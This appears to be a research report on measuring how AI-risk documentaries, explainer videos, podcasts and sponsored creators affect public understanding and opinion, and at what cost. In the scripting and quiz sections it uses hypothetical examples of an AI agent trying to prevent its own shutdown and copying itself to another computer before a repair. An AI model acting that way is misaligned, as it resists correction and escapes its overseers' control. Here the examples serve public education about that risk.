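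An AI documentary may well have a more lasting effect on policy opinions than *Good For Us* had on meals. Eating is a habit that people repeat several times a day, often with family members who have their own preferences, whereas supporting a law takes no effort and writing to a representative takes a few minutes, once. Most people also know less about AI risk than about meat, so a film has more to teach them. The public-television series that Albertson and Lawrence studied did have lasting effects on attitudes. The comparison is less encouraging for a campaign that wants members. *Good For Us* gave viewers something obvious to do the same evening, yet even pledges and reminders made little difference. Coak took a star off *The AI Doc* because it offered no overall solution.

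### Viewers who never see the film

When a documentary draws a disappointing audience, its producers often argue that it was still influential. A film can matter if a few hundred journalists, staff members and legislators see it, or hear about it, and then act in ways that affect everyone else. This argument deserves to be taken seriously, partly because it can be used to defend any film with a small audience. A producer who relies on it should say beforehand what evidence would count against it.

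*The AI Doc* has produced activity of this kind. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, invited guests to a Washington cinema on opening night. Its *Screening of THE AI DOC* lists the group's policy director among those taking questions, along with Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth organisation Encode and appears in the film. In May, The National Interest's *The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise* (2026) used the film to argue that Congress must not stay passive. Roher and Tristan Harris were still giving interviews in October, when Roher told Democracy Now! in *The AI Doc* (2026) that he was "really scared".

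Little of this is evidence that anyone changed position. The National Interest article also appears on the website of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that the Center for Humane Technology names as an ally of its campaign. The film may have given the article's author an occasion to say something the think tank already believed. That can be useful, since an argument tied to a film is easier to publish, but it is a smaller achievement than persuading an opponent.

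A producer can partly trace a film's influence by searching for a distinctive word from it. "Apocaloptimist" is rare enough that a search of news archives, committee transcripts and legislators' newsletters would find mostly references to this film, whereas a search for "AI risk" would also return much unrelated material from 2026. Counting these references will understate the film's influence, because an official can absorb an argument without naming its source. The count should also separate articles about the film, which are mostly publicity, from articles about AI policy that mention it.

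Randomizing invitations can measure a screening's effect better than simply counting the public statements that follow it. A campaign that holds private screenings for congressional offices could randomly choose which offices to invite in the spring and which in the autumn. Over the summer, researchers who don't know which offices are in which group would record every public statement about catastrophic AI risk. If 10% of offices would have made one anyway and the screening doubles that, the test needs about 196 offices in each group, or 392 of the 535 in Congress.

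Low attendance would make this test harder to run. If only a quarter of the invited offices send anyone, the gap between the lists shrinks from 10 points to 2.5, and the test needs about 2,500 offices in each list. Congress doesn't have that many, though there are about 7,400 state legislators. Staff also talk to one another, so some of the effect will spread to the uninvited group and make the film look less effective than it was. A campaign that can't fill seats can randomise by town instead. It can pair similar towns, toss a coin to decide which gets a public screening first, and compare local news coverage and letters to representatives in the months between the two screenings.

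### What to arrange before release

Researchers can be sure that nobody in a control group has seen the film only before its release. Once it is on Netflix, some of the group will have seen it, and the difference between the groups will shrink for reasons unrelated to the film's quality. The main experiment is therefore best run between the final cut and the premiere.

A test of an AI risk documentary can follow the meat study closely, with a follow-up a month later that looks like an unrelated survey. Mathur and colleagues skipped the questions beforehand because these might have revealed the study's purpose. A producer can keep the precision those questions add by including them in a broad survey on many topics a week or two before the screening. Half the participants, chosen at random, should also answer on the day of the screening, so that comparing their answers then and a month later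 shows how much of the effect fades. The other half should answer only at the follow-up, to show whether telling a researcher that they will write to their representative makes people feel bound to do it.

A full-length film is expensive to test. At the rate Hou and colleagues paid, a 104-minute film and ten minutes of questions would cost about $49.50 a person. Testing 2,300 participants, enough to detect an effect of 0.1 after drop-outs, would cost about $114,000 before fees and the follow-up, or 9% of what *The AI Doc* took in American cinemas. A half-hour version would cost a third as much but would not test the full-length film.

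The questionnaire should cover whether viewers believe the film. *Impact of NGOs' undercover videos on citizens' emotions and pro-social behaviors*, an experiment with activists' footage of farms, asked viewers whether the video was typical of French farming, whether activists had faked it and whether some of its information was distorted. It also asked how much they wanted to eat meat at that moment, to detect any reaction against the message. A useful equivalent for an AI film is to ask what share of AI researchers agree with the most alarmed person on screen. Viewers who think most of them do have learned something false, even if every interview is genuine.

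Some of the preparation costs almost nothing. Producers can give each screening, streaming service and newsletter its own link to the discussion guide, so they can see where sign-ups come from. Viewing data is harder to get because it belongs to the distributor and the platforms. Producers should ask for weekly starts, completions and viewers by region when selling the rights, since they will have little to bargain with afterwards. Focus Features acquired the worldwide rights to *The AI Doc* in October 2024, fifteen months before its premiere.

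## What audiences learn from explainer videos and podcasts

Producers of explainers promise that viewers will understand the subject better by the end, which documentary directors usually don't. Experiments suggest that short science videos can improve understanding. But viewers forget much of what they learn within a week, and the videos they find clearest sometimes teach them the least.

### Video compared with text

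Michael Noetel and colleagues combined 105 randomised trials with 7,776 students in *Video improves learning in higher education* (2021). Students who got a video in place of other teaching, such as a lecture or a set text, did slightly better on tests, with an effect size of g = 0.28 (g is d with a correction for small samples). At that size, the average student in the video group would score higher than about 61% of the other group. The effect was 0.80 when teachers added a video to their usual teaching, but those students also had more teaching. Video had a moderate advantage over static text and a very small one over a live teacher, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Should Video Lectures Be the New Normal in Higher Ed?*, and in some trials it did worse than what it replaced.

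An experiment from November 2026 comes closer to what people watch on YouTube. Dikbas Torun (2026), in *Instructional video versus text in undergraduate learning*, used a five-minute animation about the immune system that was made by Kurzgesagt, a German studio, and has more than 54 million views. Of 92 first-year students at an American university, half watched it and half read a transcript of the narration without pictures. On a multiple-choice test immediately afterwards, the viewers averaged 17.4 out of 25 and the readers 15.1 (d = 0.73). On the same test a week later, the viewers averaged 9.1 and the readers 7.3 (d = 0.85).

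The later scores overstate how much the students remembered, because each question had five options and someone who guessed every answer would average 5 points. Above that level, the viewers' scores fell from 12.4 points on the day of the lesson to 4.1, about a third of the original, and the readers' fell from 10.1 to 2.3, less than a quarter. Nobody took the test before the lesson, so some of the remaining points may reflect things the students already knew.

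Dikbas Torun notes that other comparisons of a narrated video with its transcript have had mixed results. In one experiment, students did better when they read the text twice than when they watched the video twice. In *Does the medium matter?*, Weiß and König (2022) presented the same material on nutrition as a video, a podcast or an article, and found no significant difference in what people learned.

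Whether a video is animated or shows a presenter may not matter much. Marx and König (2025), in *Comparing the effectiveness of animated videos and talking‐head videos in science communication*, made two versions of each of three nine-minute videos on nutrition, one animated and one showing a presenter speaking to the camera, with the same soundtrack. The 358 German participants learned about equally from both versions and were about equally willing to share them. A producer with a small budget could reasonably spend it on the script before animation.

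Length was more of a problem. Even in a study, 155 of the 358 participants left the page before a nine-minute video could have finished, and 103 of them left within about a minute of the "next" button appearing. Participants who spent a plausible time on the page scored 50% on the quiz, and everyone else scored 35%. That gap probably exaggerates the benefit of staying to the end, because attentive viewers also answer questions more carefully.

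AI tools now let producers make realistic footage cheaply, but the realism doesn't seem to make material much more persuasive. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preregistered experiment, presented foreign-policy material in four ways: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a long plain text and a short text. The researchers expected the video to have the strongest effect on feelings and policy preferences. Its effects were indistinguishable from those of the long plain text and marginally weaker than those of the text with images. All three long versions had stronger effects than the short text. The experiment didn't test knowledge, and it gave people text that they might never have chosen to read. The main advantage of video may be that more people will choose to watch it than to read a long text.

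### Videos that correct a mistake

Many new physics students say that after a ball leaves a juggler's hand, the throw keeps pushing it upwards until gravity overcomes the push. In fact, ignoring air resistance, only gravity acts on the ball. At the University of Sydney, Derek Muller, who later started the YouTube channel Veritasium, studied how a video could change a belief like this one.

In *Saying the wrong thing*, Muller, Bewes and colleagues had first-year students answer the same 26 questions about Newton's laws before and after watching one of four videos chosen at random. All four videos contained the same correct physics.

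| Version | Length | Average gain (out of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Concise lecture | 7:02 | 1.77 |
| Lecture with interesting extra facts | 11:22 | 2.41 |
| Lecture that states common mistakes and corrects them | 9:33 | 4.41 |
| Conversation in which a student makes the mistakes and a tutor corrects them | 11:22 | 4.77 |

The two versions that dealt with mistakes had effect sizes of 0.79 and 0.83 compared with the concise lecture. Extra time can't explain the difference, because the lecture with interesting facts was as long as the conversation but taught about half as much. Students with the least background gained most from the corrections. The most advanced students gained slightly more from them than from the concise lecture, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The corrections therefore did not seem to hold back students who didn't need them.

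Students learned more from the videos they found harder. Muller, Sharma and Reimann (2008), in *Raising cognitive load with linear multimedia to promote conceptual change*, found that students who watched a conversation about mistakes reported more mental effort and scored higher than those who watched a lecture. THE Journal's *Helll-ooo! Watching Videos Does Not Necessarily Lead to Learning* (2015) describes Muller's interviews with students. Those who watched the lecture called it "clear" and "easy to understand" and were highly confident in their answers, but their scores had hardly moved from about 6 out of 26. Those who watched the conversation called it "confusing" and scored almost 12. Some lecture viewers said they hadn't needed to pay much attention because they already knew how such things worked. They seem to have thought the correct explanation confirmed their mistaken one.

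Muller and his co-authors started with 678 students and dropped 314, mostly because they didn't finish, watched more than one video or rushed the tests. They retested the rest immediately, so the result doesn't show whether the advantage lasts a week. Physicists also agree on the answers to questions about Newton's laws, which isn't true of experts on most questions about AI risk.

### Easy explanations and overconfidence

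Psychologists call a related problem the easiness effect. When a scientific explanation is easy to follow, people find the claim more believable and become more confident that they can judge it themselves.

*Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes a study by Lisa Scharrer of the University of Münster and her colleagues. They asked 73 German adults to imagine that a friend wanted to know whether a health claim was true, for example that eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Each person read four published articles about medicine, two written for experts and two from the popular press, such as the tabloid *Bild*. After the popular articles, people agreed more with the claim, felt more confident in their understanding and were less likely to say that they needed to consult an expert. The researchers suggest that simplified accounts give readers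 the impression of having "already obtained a fairly complete picture" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*).

Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* objected to the small sample. The objection is fair, though each of the 73 people read both kinds of article, which gives more statistical power than splitting them into two groups. The articles for experts also kept more technical detail, so they differed in more than difficulty. But *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers only replaced technical terms with familiar words and got the same three results.

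The effect also occurs with videos. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, turned four psychology papers into cartoons of about two minutes and showed them to 179 students who weren't studying psychology. Some heard a plain summary of each paper, and others heard its original abstract with its jargon. On a scale from 1 to 7, viewers of the plain versions found the research more credible (5.2 compared with 4.6) and were more confident that they could evaluate it (3.5 compared with 3.1). They were not significantly more ready to make a decision without further information, and they were just as interested in looking up the paper. The students weren't tested, so the experiment can't show whether the extra confidence was misplaced.

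Warnings may not remove the easiness effect. Before the cartoons, Salzmann and colleagues showed about half of the students a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining the effect and how to resist it, but this changed none of the ratings. In an earlier experiment they review, researchers gave people false but plausible claims, some labelled as disputed by fact-checkers. The labels made readers more sceptical, but the easy texts were still more persuasive than the difficult ones.

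An easy explanation therefore has an advantage whether or not it is true. A simple video arguing that AI is harmless could benefit as much as one arguing that AI could kill everyone. Salzmann and colleagues also mention an experiment in which the effect appeared only when the information agreed with what people already believed. If the same holds for information about AI, a simple explainer may make worried viewers more confident and have little effect on the sceptics its funder wants to reach.

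Telling viewers to ask an expert is less helpful for AI risk than for blood pressure, because two AI researchers may give opposite answers. A producer can realistically hope that viewers learn that researchers disagree, and roughly why.

### What podcast listeners hear

Kurzgesagt's video script about the immune system has 1,186 words, while a three-hour podcast interview at 150 words a minute has about 27,000. The podcast guest has time to set out a whole argument, usually to people who have listened to the host for months or years.

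Few researchers have tested what people learn from science podcasts, and the experiments leave out much of what makes podcasts distinctive. In Weiß and König's comparison, people learned about as much from the podcast as from the video or the article. But the material lasted only about nine minutes, and the presenter was a student the participants didn't know. The result suggests listeners can learn facts without pictures, but it doesn't show how a three-hour episode with a host they trust would affect them.

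There is even less evidence about trust and attitudes. Regular listeners may trust a guest partly because they trust the host, and may accept a claim more readily if the host doesn't question it. Both ideas are plausible, but they need testing on people who already follow a show. A podcast's producer could do this by sending an unreleased episode on AI risk to a random half of the show's newsletter subscribers and an episode on another subject to the rest. A week or more later, both halves would answer questions about AI, the guest and the host.

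More is known about the arguments podcasts present than about what audiences learn from them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman interview podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. They used several AI models to identify guests' conclusions about AI and the reasoning behind them. Of the 209 conclusions they found on existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

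The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would pursue a future with no place for humans. Others argued that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to oversee it. Among the optimists, 10 speakers saw no credible way to reach superintelligence soon. Another optimistic argument was that AI would lack the drives that make a creature dangerous, because people design it and it doesn't evolve.

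Listeners often have to supply part of the reasoning. Across all AI topics, 76% of speakers' conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise. Guests stated more than 90% of their facts and forecasts, but left out about a third of their claims about cause and effect. Those causal claims matter because Koçak and colleagues trace about 40% of the underlying disagreements on existential risk to cause and effect, 26% to forecasts and 19% to present facts.

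Someone who hears only one guest on Lex Fridman's podcast may miss an objection to that guest's argument unless Fridman raises it. Yann LeCun argued that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies, so they will be able to manage AI's dangers too. Fifteen episodes later, Roman Yampolskiy argued that extinction leaves no second chance, which raises the question of whether LeCun's historical pattern holds for a disaster that nobody survives. LeCun, however, expects progress to be gradual enough for people to correct mistakes, so Yampolskiy's listeners would need to hear why AI's failures must be impossible to recover from. The analysis covers what guests said, so it doesn't show how often Fridman raised such objections.

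The AI models worked from summaries of what each guest had said and reconstructed the unstated premises themselves. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. The analysis didn't cover listeners, so it doesn't show which of these arguments people remembered or believed. A host can still use it to choose the strongest opposing argument before an interview and ask the guest to answer it.

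### One script, two versions

The optimists' point about drives is easy to confuse with the mistaken idea that a machine must be conscious to be dangerous. Harm depends on what a system does, whether or not it feels anything. The point about drives is a serious position, and many of the AI experts in Field's survey held a similar view. A script can correct the mistake about consciousness, but it should present the point about drives as something experts disagree about.

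A plain script states the argument and leaves the mistake out:

> An AI agent is a program that takes actions to reach a goal. Suppose a company tells one to keep its website running. The agent can't do that once someone switches it off. A capable enough agent might work this out and try to prevent the shutdown. Engineers test agents for this behaviour but can't test every situation. Some experts doubt that anyone will build agents this capable, and others think engineers can train the behaviour out of them.

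A viewer who thinks that danger requires consciousness can hear all of this and still think so. The phrase "try to prevent the shutdown" makes the agent sound like a frightened creature, so the viewer either imagines that it has become conscious or dismisses the story as science fiction.

The correcting script has the same text but begins with the mistake:

> A machine can be dangerous without being conscious. It doesn't need to wake up and decide that it wants to live, as machines do in films before they turn on their makers. A chess program has no feelings about its queen, but it protects the queen because a player who loses it usually loses the game.

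Before the sentence about experts, it adds:

The agent needs a goal and enough skill to see that a shutdown would get in the way, but it doesn't have to be afraid or want to live.

The additions make the passage about twice as long and add some 40 seconds when it is read aloud. The chess program gives viewers a familiar case that their belief can't explain, as the juggler's ball did for the physics students. The correction also comes immediately after the mistake. Muller and his co-authors warn that in some studies of written corrections, students found support for their wrong idea in the text when the correction was too indirect. A producer with two presenters could write the same passage as a conversation in which one sincerely believes that the machine would have to wake up first.

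Nobody has tested these two scripts. Muller and his co-authors could draw on decades of research on how students misunderstand motion to choose which misconceptions to include, but no comparable catalogue exists for AI risk. The objections Rethink Priorities collected are a start, and conversations with ten or fifteen likely viewers would show whether the belief about consciousness is common enough to spend 40 seconds on.

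### Testing with a short quiz

A quiz can show whether viewers learned anything, and comparing their scores with how well they expected to do can show whether they only feel informed. Marx and König's quiz is a good model. It had eight questions on each of three topics, covering figures from the video, things the presenter had said outright, and conclusions that viewers had to work out. Everyone answered all the questions, including those on the two topics their video hadn't covered, so each group served as a control for the others.

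For the AI script, a producer might recruit 300 people and randomly assign them to watch the plain script, the correcting script or an unrelated video of similar length. After watching, each person guesses how many questions they will get right on an eight-question quiz about AI, before seeing the questions. One question should include the mistake among its answers. For example, it could ask what an AI agent would need in order to resist being switched off, with the options "consciousness", "a fear of dying", "a goal that a shutdown would interrupt" and "an instruction to resist". Another should describe a new case, such as an agent that orders stock for a shop and copies itself to a second computer before a repair, and ask for the simplest explanation.

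The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Group | Expected score | Actual score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated video | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Plain script | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Correcting script | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

The plain script raised the scores people expected by two points but their actual scores by only half a point. Its viewers would leave happy and probably recommend it. With four options per question, guessing gives an average score of 2, so 3.5 is a poor result.

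A hundred people per group is enough to detect an effect of d = 0.4, about half the size of the effect Muller and his co-authors found. At the rate Hou and colleagues paid their participants, a ten-minute session for 300 people would cost about $1,300 before fees. The producer should repeat the quiz after a week, since Dikbas Torun's students forgot so much in that time.

YouTube's statistics cover views, minutes watched, likes and comments, none of which measures learning. In Marx and König's experiment, people who liked a video more tended to score higher (r = 0.35), but liking accounted for only about 12% of the variation in scores. Muller's students praised the lecture that taught them least. A quiz linked under the published video would have the same self-selection problem as a questionnaire at a premiere.

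## Comparing creators and channels on persuasion, reach and cost

A funder with a finished script can build its own channel or pay creators who already have an audience. Field experiments suggest that creators can shift their followers' political opinions a little, though none of these experiments concerned AI. The available figures on AI videos cover views, minutes and costs, so a funder has to combine the two kinds of evidence.

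### Do creators change minds?

The best evidence comes from the 2024 US election campaign. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. In August 2024 they randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. People in three of the groups received recommendations for five creators they didn't already follow:

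- **Political creators**, who comment on the news from a progressive standpoint.
- **Mostly non-political creators**, who cover subjects such as food, fashion and celebrities. The Better Internet Initiative, a US fellowship programme, had paid them to add about ten videos on climate, health, democracy or the economy.
- **Non-political creators**, who almost never mention politics and served as a placebo.

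The fourth group received progressive messages by text and email every two weeks, and the control group received nothing.

Recommendations alone had little effect on what people watched. Chmel and colleagues therefore offered a third of the people in the creator groups $20 every two weeks for passing a quiz on the videos' non-political details. These participants reported watching 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group. The main results are for these participants, roughly 360 in each creator group.

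The researchers combined people's views on policies and parties, their votes and, in January, their donations into one index. The table shows how much each group's score differed from the control group's, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more liberal positions, and asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Group | Political share of creators' videos | Just before the election | January 2025 |
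|---|---|---|---|
| Political creators | 77% | +0.08* | +0.10* |
| Mostly non-political creators | 20% | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| Non-political creators | 10% | −0.07* | −0.01 |
| Texts and emails | – | +0.03 | +0.02 |

An effect of 0.1 equals about five percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question, at least twice the effect of the average campaign advertisement. But the effect took more than four months of viewing, for which the average quiz participant earned about $113.

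Before the election, people who followed non-political creators had moved slightly to the right. Chmel and colleagues suggest that these followers moved because they spent more time on social media when conservative content was doing well. Comparing followers of the other creators with this placebo group therefore gives larger effects, 0.11 and 0.15 just before the election. Anyone quoting the study should say which comparison they are using.

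Some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 73% guessed that the study was partly about creators' influence on politics. The donations are harder to explain that way. In January, participants divided $100 among ten charities, knowing that the researchers would pay out 50 of the choices. In the control group, 61% gave to a liberal cause. The share was 13 points higher among followers of the mostly non-political creators, 8 points higher among followers of the political ones and 5 points higher among people who got the texts and emails. The donation results held up well when the researchers corrected for the 94 comparisons they had made, but the results on attitudes were weaker.

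The mostly non-political creators had about as much influence as the political ones with far fewer political videos, and their followers rated them as more trustworthy. Chmel and colleagues conclude that the mostly non-political creators persuade more per political video. If people in each group watched 60 videos, about 12 would have been political in the mostly non-political group and 46 in the political group, which makes each political video from a mostly non-political creator about three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about ±0.1, as large as the effects themselves, and because the calculation assumes that the fortieth political video has as much effect as the first.

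For a funder concerned about AI, this is a modest argument for paying a science or cooking creator to make an occasional video about it. The Frame Fellowship's 60% quota for AI content is much closer to the political creators' 77%. Asking a creator to change subject also carries some risk. Chmel and colleagues cite a study of Instagram influencers who suddenly became political after the Israel–Hamas conflict began, and whose loyal followers then disengaged.

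The experiment found no effect on voter registration, turnout or protest, or on which issues people considered most important. This is discouraging for AI campaigns, because much of the public already accepts that AI is dangerous but gives the issue low priority.

### Shorter and newer trials

*What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2026) reports a month-long field experiment with college students. According to Chmel and colleagues, the experiment found no change in attitudes. A month may be too short, or the effect may be smaller than the larger study suggests.

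A trial in Nigeria provides better evidence on how long effects last. Fraiberger (2026) randomised 73,136 users of X who had engaged with hate speech. For 20 weeks, some received videos in which Nigerian celebrities encouraged better behaviour towards other ethnic groups. The campaign reduced hate content by 2.5% to 5.5%, and about three-quarters of the reduction remained over the next four months. Because Fraiberger measured what people posted, polite survey answers can't explain the result.

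These results don't transfer directly to AI risk. The Nigerian videos asked people to do less of something they already did, and the American creators promoted positions their followers had heard many times, whereas a video about AI risk has to explain an unfamiliar argument. Many people know little about AI risk, which may make them easier to persuade, and Chmel and colleagues found somewhat larger effects among people who had used social media less. But people in both trials saw the content repeatedly over months, so a sponsor who pays for one video should expect a smaller effect that fades sooner.

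### Reach

ControlAI's own channel drew about 8,000 views over 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and the *SciShow* episode ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

View counts can mislead a sponsor. Some people watch a video twice, and fans of AI safety videos tend to subscribe to several of the same channels, so adding up the channels' views overstates the number of people reached. Some creators buy views through advertising. One creator suggests checking the ratio of likes to views. A podcast with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a ratio of 0.25%, which is 20 to 40 times lower than he would expect without paid promotion. Sponsors can ask creators for a breakdown of where their views came from.

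Building a channel can work very well. 80,000 Hours made two long videos for its channel AI in Context in 2025. The first, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, dramatises AI 2027, a scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses humans. The second is about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The producers published these figures in December 2025, except for the last row, which is calculated from the others.

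| | First video | Second video |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar | 525 | 144 |

The producers had expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. With 50,000 views of the same average length, it would have delivered about three viewer-minutes per dollar, less than an ordinary YouTube advertisement. Funders hear about AI in Context because its first video did so well, and a new channel is much more likely to get views in the forecast range.

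The team credits the cinematic look, the storytelling, a strong opening, the presenter Aric Floyd and constant testing of titles and thumbnails. It also promoted the first video in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people, which most new channels can't do. With only two videos, nobody can tell which of these mattered most. Hank Green publicly urged his followers to watch the second video twice, but the producers saw no obvious rise in its views. Scriptwriting limits their output most, and each video took 9 to 11 weeks.

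They don't know who watches or whether viewers do anything differently afterwards. They guess that an hour of viewing is worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website.

### Pricing a minute of attention

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to put channels like these on one scale. Their model was GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do per dollar. Chen works for Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety videos, and Abramovitch helps to allocate its grants. Their measure is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute per dollar:

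views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm ÷ cost

The first three terms give the minutes that people spent watching. Where creators didn't supply data, Abramovitch assumed that the average viewer watched a third of a video. The cost includes the creator's time at a market salary, minus any income from advertising and sponsors. The other three terms are weights:

- **Qa, audience.** A random member of the human population counts as 1, and more influential viewers count for more. Typical values run from 0.1 to 100.
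- **Qf, fidelity.** This measures how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles. If a funder would swap four minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, it scores 0.25. Typical values run from 0.01 to 10.
- **Qm, alignment.** This runs from 1, for exactly the message the funder wants to spread, to −1, for its opposite.

*Writing Doom*, a 27-minute fictional film about AI risk by Suzy Shepherd, makes a simple example. It has about 507,000 views and cost at most $20,000. If viewers watched a third of it on average and every weight is 1, the result is

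507,000 × 27 × 1/3 ÷ $20,000 = 228 viewer-minutes per dollar

If it cost only $10,000, which is possible, the result doubles to 456.

Abramovitch found that good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. The best performers were Species and the interview podcast *Cognitive Revolution*, which both earn money from their content, and well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and very short clips generally did worse. For comparison, he calculated that a dollar buys about 8 minutes of viewing if it is spent on YouTube advertising and about 10 if it is spent paying people the average global wage to watch.

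That comparison favors the channels, because it weights their minutes but not those of the two benchmarks. Abramovitch estimated that Miles's videos had cost about $1 million over ten years and drawn 31.6 million viewer-minutes. That is 32 unweighted minutes per dollar, four times as many as advertising buys. Applying his audience weight of 12 for Miles raises the figure to 379, which makes the advantage look nearly fifty-fold.

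The weights can also reverse a ranking. In the next table, the first column of results is unweighted. The second is for a funder who wants more people to become AI researchers, and so gives Miles's audience a weight of 12 and the others 1. The third is for a funder who uses the same audience weights but thinks the AI 2027 scenario is misleading, and so gives the AI in Context video an alignment weight of 0.3. The 12 is Abramovitch's, and the other weights are illustrative.

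| Work | No weights | Wants more researchers | Also doubts AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Context, first video | 525 | 525 | 158 |
| *Writing Doom* | 228 | 228 | 228 |
| Robert Miles | 32 | 379 | 379 |

Neither funder has made an error. The largest difference in unweighted minutes per dollar is about 17-fold, while the typical range for the audience weight alone is 1,000-fold, so the result depends mostly on judgment. Abramovitch accepts that the alignment weight in particular depends on the funder's values, and he published the spreadsheet so others could enter their own.

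Mistakes in the data also affected the scores. One creator replied that Abramovitch had overstated the cost of his short clips threefold and got their viewing time wrong by a factor of ten, and that the correct score was 389, not 18. He pointed out that the 17 million views listed for the Future of Life Institute's podcast were for the institute's entire channel, and that the podcast itself had about 1 million. He also thought it was far too high to assume that viewers watch a third of a podcast, since they watched only 12% of his own most popular ones. Rational Animations told Abramovitch that it had spent about $4.4 million, about a quarter more than he had estimated.

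Subtracting income from costs causes another problem. *Cognitive Revolution* had costs of about $750,000 and income of $500,000, so the subtraction triples its score. If its income rose to $750,000, the formula would divide by zero. Abramovitch concedes that the podcast "somewhat breaks" his formulas. An excellent channel that is profitable may have no use for a donation, so a donor should ask what the next dollar would add. Abramovitch acknowledges this too, and notes that his figures are averages.

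### Watching and acting

The most common objection was that watch time isn't the same as impact. Michael Dickens, a commenter, suspected that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first. If the value to each viewer grows with the square root of the minutes watched, a hundred people watching one minute each produce a total value of 100, while one person watching a hundred minutes produces 10. Abramovitch's formula gives both a score of 100.

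Abramovitch replied that diminishing returns aren't steep enough to change the results much, that he counts the minutes people actually watch, and that longer videos are more likely to lead to action. He asked when anyone had last acted because of a video under a minute long. That is a reasonable challenge to short clips, but counting minutes watched doesn't show that each minute is worth the same. The election experiment gives Dickens some support, since people assigned to political creators saw roughly four times as much political content but weren't persuaded four times as much. The creators also differed in other ways, so a fairer test would randomly assign viewers to a short or a long cut of the same video.

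Other critics would instead count the actions viewers take. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), the creator who had disputed his own score describes a Siliconversations video that urged viewers to email their representatives using ControlAI's online tool. The video produced more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 per 100 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had 1.4 million views, but he understood from people at both organisations that it led to far fewer emails. Even if it had produced 2,000, the rate would have been 0.14 per 100 views.

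The Siliconversations video was entirely about sending the email, so it probably did more to mobilise people who were already worried than to persuade anyone else. The essay also admits that counting immediate actions is short-sighted, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years.

Abramovitch largely agrees about the goal. He says a funder is "really trying to buy" engagement, career changes, protests or letters to the government, and he planned to give articles and books more weight because reading takes more effort. The essay proposes multiplying views by the rate of successful calls to action, and using new weights for originality and for how neglected a type of content is. The action rate would be an improvement because producers can measure it, but the new weights would make the scores even more subjective. If a funder misjudges five weights by a factor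 of two in the same direction, the final score is wrong by a factor of 32.

### Cost per lasting change of mind

A funder whose aim is to change public opinion can estimate that directly:

cost ÷ (people who watch enough × net share who change their view × share of that change that lasts)

"Net" means after subtracting people who move the other way. Here is the calculation for support for a law on advanced AI, measured three months after viewing, with four assumptions:

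- Each view represents 0.8 of a person, because some people watch more than once.
- A third of those people watch long enough to follow the argument.
- The video raises support among them by 3 percentage points. This falls between the 1 or 2 points typical of a campaign advertisement and the 5 points or so from months of paid viewing.
- A quarter of that increase remains after three months. Fraiberger found that three-quarters lasted, but after 20 weeks of messages.

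Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 1/3 × 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.002, or two lasting changes of mind per 1,000 views. The fee for the paid collaboration in the table is an assumption. The last row shows the first AI in Context video with the number of views its producers had hoped to get.

| Work | Cost | Views | Lasting changes | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Context, first video | $160,000 | 8.9 million | 17,800 | $9 |
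| *Writing Doom* | $20,000 | 507,000 | 1,014 | $20 |
| ControlAI's paid collaboration | $100,000 (assumed) | 1.6 million | 3,200 | $31 |
| AI in Context, second video | $174,000 | 2.7 million | 5,400 | $32 |
| First video with 50,000 views | $160,000 | 50,000 | 100 | $1,600 |

A new channel will probably get a mixture of the results in the first and last rows. If one video in ten drew 8.9 million views and the others drew 50,000 each, each lasting change would cost about $86. The paid collaboration looks better, mainly because the sponsor can use an established creator's past videos to estimate how many people will watch the next one.

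These cost estimates are rough. If the collaboration raised support by only 1 point and a tenth of the increase lasted, each lasting change would cost $234. If it raised support by 6 points and three-quarters lasted, each would cost about $5. If it had no effect, as in the month-long TikTok trial, the spending produced no change.

The calculation also assumes that every audience responds alike, which is unlikely. Subscribers to an AI safety channel may already support the law, leaving few for a video to persuade. A video on a trusted cooking channel may persuade a larger share of its viewers. With the fee assumed here, the collaboration would match the first AI in Context video if its effect on each viewer were about 3.5 times as large.

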